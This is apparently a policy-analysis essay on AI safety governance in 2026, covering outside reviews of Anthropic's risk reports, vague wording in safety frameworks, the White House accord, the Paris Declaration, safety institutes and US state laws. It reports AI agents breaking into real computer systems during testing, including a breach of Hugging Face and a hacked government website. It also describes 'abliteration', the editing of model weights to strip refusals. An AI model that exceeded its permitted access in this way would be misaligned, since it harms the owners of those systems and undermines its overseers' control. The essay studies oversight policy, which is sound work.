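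At least METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It had less independence in a lighter review that it published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a company with a veto could suppress a damaging review without the public learning that it existed.

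Reviewers can miss faults even when a company gives them generous access. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document. A reviewer who checks the reasoning in a risk report can easily miss such a fault, because the company's staff may sincerely believe that the safeguard works.

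Outside reviewers also get access only if a company invites them. Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, if its trust requests one. Otherwise, its policy requires a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The company's own leaders and trustees decide whether both conditions hold. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further than its policy requires. Companies that have published no framework have given evaluators much less to review.

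### Where uncertainty justifies vague wording

Companies can reasonably defend discretionary wording. Nobody knows how capable the next models will be or which tests will still be informative, so a precise rule may prove useless or harmful. A flexible rule may work better across a range of possible futures than one based on a single forecast. Anthropic now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models.

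Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that the difficulty is real. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while other obstacles halve it, leaving the pace of progress unchanged. This could be counted as a doubling or as no change. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because the obstacles might keep cancelling out the help from AI. It had already revised the threshold in April.

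METR's work supports the defence too. Bot Mutiny reported that after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR's evaluators said they would not be surprised if the true rate of improvement was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. A threshold of twice the old rate falls in the middle of that range, so more precise wording would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed it.

But the same uncertainty makes it risky to leave the decision to the company. Anthropic redefined the threshold twice in the months when its models were approaching it. It published its reasons both times, and the changes may well have been improvements, but readers have no way to tell whether the new definitions were better or just more convenient for the company.

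Technical uncertainty can't be the only reason the 12 frameworks are vague. The researchers who scored them calculated that a company would reach 54 percent if it adopted the best practice already found among its peers on every criterion, three times the median of 18 percent. The companies all face much the same uncertainty about AI, yet the typical framework contains much less than the best parts of the others.

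The 36 points between 18 and 54 are a little under half of the 82 that separate the median framework from a perfect score. Uncertainty might account for much of the remaining 46, which no company's practice has yet covered. These figures are rough because they depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria, and a small company may be unable to afford every practice that suits a large one. They also measure what companies wrote down, so a company could raise its score by making promises it later fails to keep.

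The White House scores show a similar gap. Of the 30 indicators, 29 were met by at least one company, so a company that matched the best of its peers on each indicator would have scored 97 percent. The actual average was 53 percent. Some indicators make little sense for some signatories, but most of what the pledges asked for was clearly possible.

The defence is also much stronger for some clauses than for others. It is hard to specify in 2026 which test will reveal a dangerous capability in 2028, but a company can already name the person who can stop a release, or promise to tell a government when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's policy is quite exact on such matters. If the company starts using a model internally that its risk reports ought to cover, it must publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days. When an outside review is compulsory, it must send the reviewers the risk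 report within a week of giving it to the board.

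## Autumn 2026: the White House accord and agreements among smaller groups

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing them. An OpenAI system breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In September OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces that autumn's push for safety rules partly to these incidents, and cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers in an essay to pace their work on the strongest models. Campaigners launched a movement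 called Team Human to demand an international agreement to slow AI down, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #83* (2026).

The pressure did not produce a US federal law. Instead, six American companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, and nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris in November. Both groups were far smaller than the one that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February.

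### What one objection can do in the Senate

Some American legislators did want binding rules. In mid-September the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The same week another Republican, John Kennedy, tried to pass an "AI Emergency Button Act" by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. The Senate blocked the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

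A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, at about the time of the White House accord. Two of his other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). Unanimous consent is close to a pure case of Underdal's law, because each of the hundred senators holds a veto and only bills acceptable to all of them can pass.

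One senator's objection blocks only the expedited route to passing a bill, so it does not explain why the United States had no federal law, and Warner promised to keep pushing. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between the parties had also stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Trump opposed federal legislation. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that advances in the technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

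### One page with two names

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after meeting the companies' leaders. Some reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, both names refer to the same one-page document, which has the first as its title and uses the second to describe the agreement.

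Trump signed a separate executive order the same day, as Compton explained in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House's December statement names SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the White House's 2023 pledges but did not sign the accord.

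The signatories write in the accord's central sentence that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. They gave no dates in September, but in December they agreed on deadlines with the White House. Stan (2026) sets out these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company should have | Deadline added in December | What remains open |
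|---|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Ways to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| Internal team | Staff with enough authority to stop models hacking into systems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External audit | An independent assessment | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor may see, when the audit must end and who may read it |
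| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors that reviews reports on the controls | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding" and had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". Breaking it would not be illegal, and the White House announced no penalty for doing so. A company that broke it would still risk embarrassment and the president's anger. His anger may matter more than it seems to, because the federal government buys AI systems and decides which advanced chips Nvidia may export. A company might therefore keep the promise for reasons unrelated to its wording.

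Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, used to negotiate agreements with companies for the American committee that reviews foreign investment. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise phrased that way.

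The accord uses the word "will" only at the end, where the companies promise they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety, and Martin thinks Trump's signature could signal that officials would not object. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly already holding such talks. The accord's firmest promise was therefore something some of the companies wanted to do anyway, so it has little depth in Downs and colleagues' sense.

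Martin's other criticism would apply even to a better-worded text. Companies will move money and staff from capability to safety only if an extra dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability, and the accord does not change what either earns. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to press reports on its leaked prospectus, so it could not easily ignore the difference in returns.

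Duball also noticed that when Trump was asked which agencies would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Making a false public statement about safety is one of the few ways a company can get into legal trouble over a voluntary promise. It is much easier to prove that a company lied about hiring an auditor than to prove that it did not really believe it should hire one.

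The accord had defenders. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms less favourably: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

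The accord alone does not show whether anyone diluted it, and there is no public draft with firmer verbs to compare it with. The companies may have resisted the word "will", or the administration, which opposed regulation, may never have asked for it.

### What the December deadlines add

Zuckerberg's claim that the accord was only a start has some support. The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December the task force met all six signatories, and the companies agreed to the deadlines it set (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

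The deadlines are still voluntary, but they turn several vague beliefs into specific actions that a company either takes or does not. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company for its roadmap and the name of its auditor. The 2023 pledges had neither deadlines nor official follow-up. A government body that repeatedly reconvenes the signatories may improve compliance more than better wording would.

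Some of the acts are easy, however. All six companies (counting xAI for SpaceX) were among the 12 that METR found had published a safety framework, so they presumably already employed people to monitor the safety of their models. Forming an internal team may require little more than designating those people as the team.

Hiring an auditor is probably a more demanding commitment. Legislators had removed compulsory audits from California's SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and a year later six of the largest developers accepted a voluntary version. But they agreed to hire an auditor, and audits can differ greatly. A company could hire a consultancy on 30 December to confirm that its safety team exists and holds meetings. It could also give evaluators access to its unreleased models and internal data, as Anthropic did with METR, and let them publish their findings. Either would meet the deadline,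 but outsiders would learn much about the models only from the second.

METR took no money for its study of Anthropic, but an auditor has a reason to be lenient when its client pays it and can replace it next year. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but they work under professional rules and official supervision. The December commitments include no such rules or supervision for AI auditors.

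### What the Paris Declaration requires

On 9 November 2026, heads of state and government from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration. So did the chief executives of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A system belonging to another of these companies had previously broken into Hugging Face's system.

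The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) uses the word "risk" 13 times, compared with once in the 2025 Paris statement and not at all in the New Delhi declaration. It names the dangers, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It also mentions the international network of AI safety institutes, now renamed. Negotiators had cut mention of the network from the 2025 statement.

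| Subject | Firm part | Qualifier or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | All parties "are committed to establishing" a common framework for testing models and managing risks | No date and nobody in charge |
| Published findings | They "agree to publish" findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; the repository "could" include test results |
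| Safety standards | They commit to "strict compliance", with official oversight and independent evaluation | Only with standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Disclosure and outside tests | Developers commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | They support outside tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate" |
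| Shutdown | Developers commit to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control"; no rule on when to use them |
| Incident reporting | All parties are committed to reporting and early warning | They "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether" a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels, without retaliation | Concerns must be about "systemic risks" and have "reasonable grounds" |
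| Liability | None | Governments "recognize the need" to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |

The shutdown duty is the most important addition. Participants at Bletchley only discussed off-switches, and the Seoul commitments set out when companies should stop but did not require a mechanism for stopping. The Paris Declaration requires that mechanism, though it does not specify when to use it. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed both the Seoul and Paris texts, so their combined commitments cover the mechanism and the conditions for stopping.

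A switch also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. A developer that discovers a break-in two weeks after it happened cannot undo it by stopping the model. Monitoring is therefore just as important, but the wording on it is softer, and developers only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring.

The words "within their control" exclude models that other people have downloaded. This is more a technical limit than a concession, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The signatories acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", in which a user edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but they also want to preserve the benefits of openly released models. Hugging Face and Mistral would probably not have signed a text that condemned open release. The Bletchley Declaration avoided this disagreement by leaving out open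 models, so even acknowledging the risk goes further.

The wording on outside tests is harder to excuse. In one passage all the parties promise to comply with safety standards "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A few lines later, the developers qualify their promise to support such evaluation with two uses of "appropriate" and a clause about existing practices. A developer that wanted to avoid an evaluator would rely on the second passage. The number of qualifiers suggests that somebody asked for each of them, but without a draft this is only a guess.

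The commitment on incident reporting is weaker still, although the summer's break-ins were the obvious argument for reporting. The parties agreed to report incidents, but did not specify which incidents, to whom or by when. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI already have fixed reporting deadlines under the EU code, so the Paris Declaration adds little for them.

The whistleblower promise is firmer, and it covers "employees and other relevant stakeholders", which could include contractors. Only governments made it, though, and the American government did not sign. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could in principle send a warning to a British or French reporting channel, but neither government could do much if the company then fired the engineer.

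The promise of strict compliance has the same limit, because its force depends on what each country's authorities have required. The United States had no federal safety law for frontier models, so the promise may add little there.

### Who did not sign in Paris

The United States, China, India, Germany, Italy, South Korea and the European Union did not sign the declaration, nor did Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI or any Chinese developer. The declaration does not explain why, or show whether the organisers invited all of these governments and companies.

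The American absence at least fits the administration's stated rejection of global governance. It may also explain why some American companies stayed away, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the declaration and Trump's accord.

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, complaining partly about its treatment of national security. It has now signed the Paris Declaration, which deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This makes the complaint look more sincere than it did when Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt with none of them.

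The list of companies also makes the declaration's coverage look broader than it is. The shutdown and disclosure duties apply to "developers of frontier models", a term the declaration does not define. They may never apply to Hugging Face, which is best known for hosting other developers' models, Synthesia, which makes AI video, or Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. By mid-2026, Mistral had still not published the full safety framework it promised in Seoul. That promise had a deadline and could be checked, but its new commitments are undated, so Mistral could easily fall short of them without anyone being able to prove it.

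### The UN's Global Dialogue

The United Nations, by contrast, has a forum that all 193 member states may attend, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A General Assembly resolution created it in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the resolution provides for another session in New York in 2027. The Dialogue covers only non-military uses of AI, and its main product is a summary by the co-chairs.

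Unlike a declaration, a summary does not need every government's agreement, so the organisers did not have to water down a common text. But a summary also obliges nobody to do anything. The Dialogue's main advantage is that governments with no AI companies can take part without waiting for an invitation. Sierra Leone was the only sub-Saharan African government to sign in Paris.

### Did the smaller groups write stronger texts?

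The table compares the three initiatives. None has a penalty.

| | White House accord | Paris Declaration | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Six American companies and the US president | Nine governments and nine companies | Open to 193 states |
| Precision | Four layers of control on one page | Named measures, several with qualifiers | Subjects for discussion |
| Firmest wording on safety | Companies "should implement" controls and audits | Developers "commit to implement" shutdown mechanisms | No commitments |
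| Deadlines | None at first; two dates added in December | None | Dates for meetings only |
| Verification | Auditors that the companies hire, and meetings with a government task force | Some independent evaluation, but nobody to check the promises as a whole | None |

The Paris Declaration is stronger than the New Delhi declaration, which had about five times as many signatories and no safety duties. The UN Dialogue, the largest of the groups, produced no duties at all. So far, the larger groups have agreed to less, as Underdal would have predicted.

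The accord fits the pattern less well. It had the fewest parties, but its September wording was weaker than that of the Paris Declaration or the Seoul commitments. Even a small group can include a very unwilling party whose agreement it needs. Here that party was Trump's government, which opposed regulation but without which the accord could hardly go ahead. The same government was not party to the Paris Declaration.

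Self-selection probably explains much of the rest. A government that wants safety duties is more likely to attend a meeting about them, so the Paris Declaration may be strong because of who attended rather than how few did. Its duties also require very little of some signatories, such as Bahrain and Sierra Leone, which have no leading frontier developer to supervise. Like the strict pact in the five-state example, the signatory governments cover only a small part of frontier development. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic partly make up for this, since a company can accept a duty that its own government has refused.

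The summer's incidents are the other likely cause, and both texts reflect them. The accord calls for staff who can stop models from hacking into systems. The Paris Declaration mentions "AI control incidents" and requires shutdown mechanisms even during training and internal use, before a model reaches the public. The New Delhi declaration, which governments agreed on months before the break-ins, has no comparable language.

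But the incidents do not explain how far each text went. They did not get a safety bill through the Senate or bring the American government to Paris. Within six weeks, the same incidents led to a text that used "should" in Washington and one that used "commit" in Paris. They probably put severe risks back on the agenda, while the parties negotiating each text decided what to promise about them.

The effect of group size is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents, because no large group of governments has negotiated a summit declaration since the break-ins. The Geneva summit in 2027 should be the next test. If 80 or 90 governments there accept a duty to report incidents or agree to require shutdown mechanisms, the incidents will look more important than the size of the group. If the governments return to general principles after the Swiss hosts propose something stronger, that will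 be better evidence that seeking broad agreement weakens the measures.

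## How much protection diluted measures give in different futures

A weak agreement can help in four ways. It can restrain its signatories directly, as when a company delays a model because it promised to. It can create institutions that outlast a summit, such as a testing body or a regular scientific report. Legislators can use it as a template for law. And it can give governments a forum for acting after a shock, as the Vienna Convention did before the Montreal Protocol.

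A diluted measure can also do harm. Politicians may treat a voluntary pledge as a reason not to pass a stronger rule. The public may feel safer than it is and accept risks it would otherwise refuse. And an undemanding text can become the standard, so that anyone who asks for more seems unreasonable.

It is hard to show that a pledge directly restrained companies, because compliance scores record what companies published, not what they would have done without the pledge. The most encouraging evidence is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). This is close to the procedure that companies accepted in Seoul. But Anthropic and OpenAI had similar policies before Seoul, and any company has its own reasons to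 avoid being linked to a biological attack.

### The safety report and the institutes after Bletchley

The evidence for lasting institutions is better. Ministers at Bletchley supported a single report on the science of AI, and by February 2026 this had become a series. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The series also survived the Paris summit, where the French organisers sidelined its authors, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025).

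The second edition covers less than the first, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio explains that it now concentrates on risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible if the panel covers the topics that were dropped. The countries listed as nominating advisers include China, India and Brazil, but not the United States.

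The British and Indian ministers both wrote forewords to the second edition. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued in his that safety in developing countries depends on fair access to computing power and data.

The report's influence on policy is modest but visible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which shaped SB 53, took its definition of artificial general intelligence from the series. But at the recent pace of AI progress, each yearly edition is badly out of date before the next one appears. Bengio and colleagues estimated that, in one year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour.

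The safety institutes have lasted too, though the British institute, the American one and the international network have all dropped "safety" from their names.

| Body | Original name | Later names | Change of mandate | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | No focus on bias or freedom of speech | Testing models before release |
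| United States | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), autumn 2026 | Also guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation | Voluntary testing agreements with developers |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, November 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | More emphasis on measurement | The same ten members |

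The changes were substantive. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Britain had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The American centre now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These examples do not include loss of control, which governments had discussed at length at Bletchley.

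Some of the American work grew anyway. A taskforce that the original institute set up to test national security risks had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. But by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this will let politicians soften the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

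The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Both bodies began in the same month with the same name, and both depend on voluntary access to models, so the difference between them today is probably due more to national politics than to anything agreed at Bletchley.

The British institute has the stronger record. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free testing software. But the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

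That weakness mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration reversed the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work.

The interruption lasted 17 days. The EU code's standard for most tests is about four weeks, so a tester who receives a model 17 days late could lose more than half of the testing time. Britain regained access only because another government reversed its decision.

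The international network grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued in Seoul, another text without legal force, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Britain became the network's coordinator when the members renamed it, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States is still a member, but China and India are not.

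In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, but the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of 2026 could ask those auditors to use it, which would make the results easier to compare.

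### How safety frameworks became state law

Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. California law now requires the largest developers to do so, and New York law will from January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law. The EU code also ties these frameworks to law by letting signatories use them to show compliance with the AI Act.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and comply with" a framework and publish it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that does not do so, and courts can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

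The table also draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for reporting deadlines and on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the Illinois audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What the state can enforce | Publishing a framework and following it; reporting serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but with incident reports due within 72 hours | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
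| What the company decides | Its thresholds and safeguards, and when to revise them | The same, though a regulator can add reporting rules | Probably much the same, but an auditor will check |

California law requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company that releases a model above its own risk limit may break the law as well as its promise. But the law doesn't set that limit, so the company could avoid a violation by raising it first.

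Vague wording also makes a breach harder to prove. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. All twelve companies they studied scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used terms such as "severe" without a way to measure them, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company had misjudged whether a risk was severe.

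Such a law could even encourage vague promises, because breaking a precise one is now easier to punish. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The company gave other reasons, and the timing alone does not show that the law contributed.

The penalties are small. The most extensive duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of their revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is many times higher.

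It is also unclear how much of this began in Seoul. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into statutory duties. But in February 2024, three months before the summit, Senator Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which also required safety plans. After the governor vetoed that bill, his expert group published recommendations, and Wiener's office changed SB 53 to follow them more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

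The Seoul text probably made the duty easier to accept. Brookings estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, and the five it named (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) had already published frameworks. The law required little new of them. Its main effect may be to stop a company from abandoning its framework altogether, which the Seoul text could not do.

Some voluntary pledges never become law. In 2024 leading AI companies promised at the Munich Security Conference to limit the risks to elections, partly by developing tools to detect AI-generated content. Kraus reports that the pledge expired at the end of the year and that the next conference made no effort to replace it. A study that started from today's laws and traced them back to earlier pledges would miss this one.

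### California's law as a floor or a ceiling

New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence that a modest standard can weaken a more ambitious one. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and they replaced much of its text with SB 53's.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
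|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if a model creates an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage | Publish a framework and follow it, as in California |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Models covered | Training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million | California's definition, without the cost condition |

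Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the ban on releasing dangerous models, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the penalties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law also lacks an audit requirement that legislators had considered.

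The ban was the most important loss because it would have set a limit independent of the company's own framework, although a court would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the word "unreasonable", but it does not explain why the maximum fine had to fall by 90 percent.

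Hochul might have demanded a weaker bill even if California had passed nothing. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, and Alston & Bird point out that she signed the act eight days after President Trump issued an order to challenge burdensome state AI laws. But SB 53 gave her a finished text to copy and a respectable reason for copying it, to create a "unified benchmark", as she put it.

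New York's act goes further than California's. Its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, whereas California removed a similar power from its Attorney General. New York also requires companies to report incidents sooner than California does.

Illinois went further by requiring annual audits, which the other two states had dropped. By June 2025, according to the Californian experts, Illinois legislators were already considering a bill that included audits, so the idea did not come from SB 53. It also did not come from Seoul, where companies agreed only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". A later law can therefore exceed an earlier standard. But the audits do not begin until 2028, and Congress could override all three states' laws before then.

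### Pledges as an argument against legislation

In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, and the three governments argued in a joint paper for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete in a global race. Kraus connects France's reversal to the start-up Mistral. Cédric O, a former minister and one of Mistral's founders, warned that the cost of complying with the act "could kill Mistral".

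This was a clear attempt at displacement, but it failed in its main aim because the EU kept binding duties for general-purpose models. The attempt may have helped keep those duties short and general, leaving the detail to the code of practice.

The evidence from Britain is less direct. When asked about mandatory commitments in 2024, the responsible ministry pointed to the voluntary ones, and Kraus found the government still delaying AI legislation a year later. A law may seem less urgent when an institute can get most of what it wants by asking. Ministers may also worry that they would lose the companies' goodwill by passing a law, or they may have put growth first.

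Trump's September 2026 accord is the most recent case. But he had opposed regulation long before then, so the companies' promises probably gave him a better argument for a decision he had already made.

The accord also didn't end the debate in Congress. Twenty-six members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus in November to work on AI safety laws. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus's leaders cited the summer's break-ins by AI agents. A caucus can draft and promote bills but cannot pass them, so its formation is evidence only of continued interest.

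Supporters of voluntary agreements can point out that politicians also use pledges to argue for legislation, as Wiener did with SB 53. It is awkward for a company to argue that it can't comply with a law requiring what it has already publicly promised to do. Legislators can also learn from pledges which measures companies can carry out, and pledges provide some protection while a bill is pending.

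Both arguments are missing evidence. Laws that passed are easy to count, but there is no record of a bill that nobody wrote because a pledge seemed sufficient. People who blame a pledge for the absence of a law often cannot show that the law would have had enough votes without the pledge. California is reasonably good evidence that pledges can help, and the joint paper of 2023 shows that governments do use self-regulation to argue against rules. These two cases are not enough to estimate reliably how often either happens.

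### When a weak pact does more harm than good

A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on:

value = d + B(p − q)

Here d is the direct benefit of the weak pact and B is the value of a binding rule. The pact raises the chance of that rule by p, for example by giving legislators a template, and lowers it by q, for example by making them complacent.

Suppose d = 1 and B = 10. If the pact raises the chance of a binding rule by 15 percentage points (p = 0.15) and lowers it by 5 (q = 0.05), its value is 1 + 10(0.15 − 0.05) = 2. The pact does net harm only if q − p is greater than d/B, which is 0.1 in this example.

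| Situation | d | B | p | q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pact mostly helps legislators | 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Break-even | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| The pact mostly delays them | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1 |
| The pact has no direct benefit | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| The binding rule is ten times as valuable | 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −4 |

The last two rows have the same modest displacement of a net 5 percentage points. With d = 1 and B = 10, the pact would still have a value of 0.5. But if the pact achieves nothing by itself, or if a great deal depends on the binding rule, the same displacement makes the pact harmful. People who expect catastrophic risks from AI therefore have more reason to fear weak pacts than people who expect moderate risks, even if both groups agree about how legislators will react.

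Nobody can measure p and q to within 10 percentage points from a few laws and one joint paper. The formula is still useful because it shows that, besides counting the laws that followed a pledge, one needs to know what the pledge achieved directly and how valuable those laws are.

The New York case suggests refining the estimate, since a weak text may change which law passes. Suppose a strong law is worth 10 and a weak copy of an existing standard is worth 3. If a pact worth 1 on its own raises the chance of the weak law by 40 percentage points and lowers the chance of the strong one by 15, its total value is 1 + (3 × 0.4) − (10 × 0.15) = 0.7. If it lowers the chance of the strong law by 30 points instead, the total falls to −0.8. Counting laws alone would make both cases look like successes, because in both the pact makes it more likely that some law passes.

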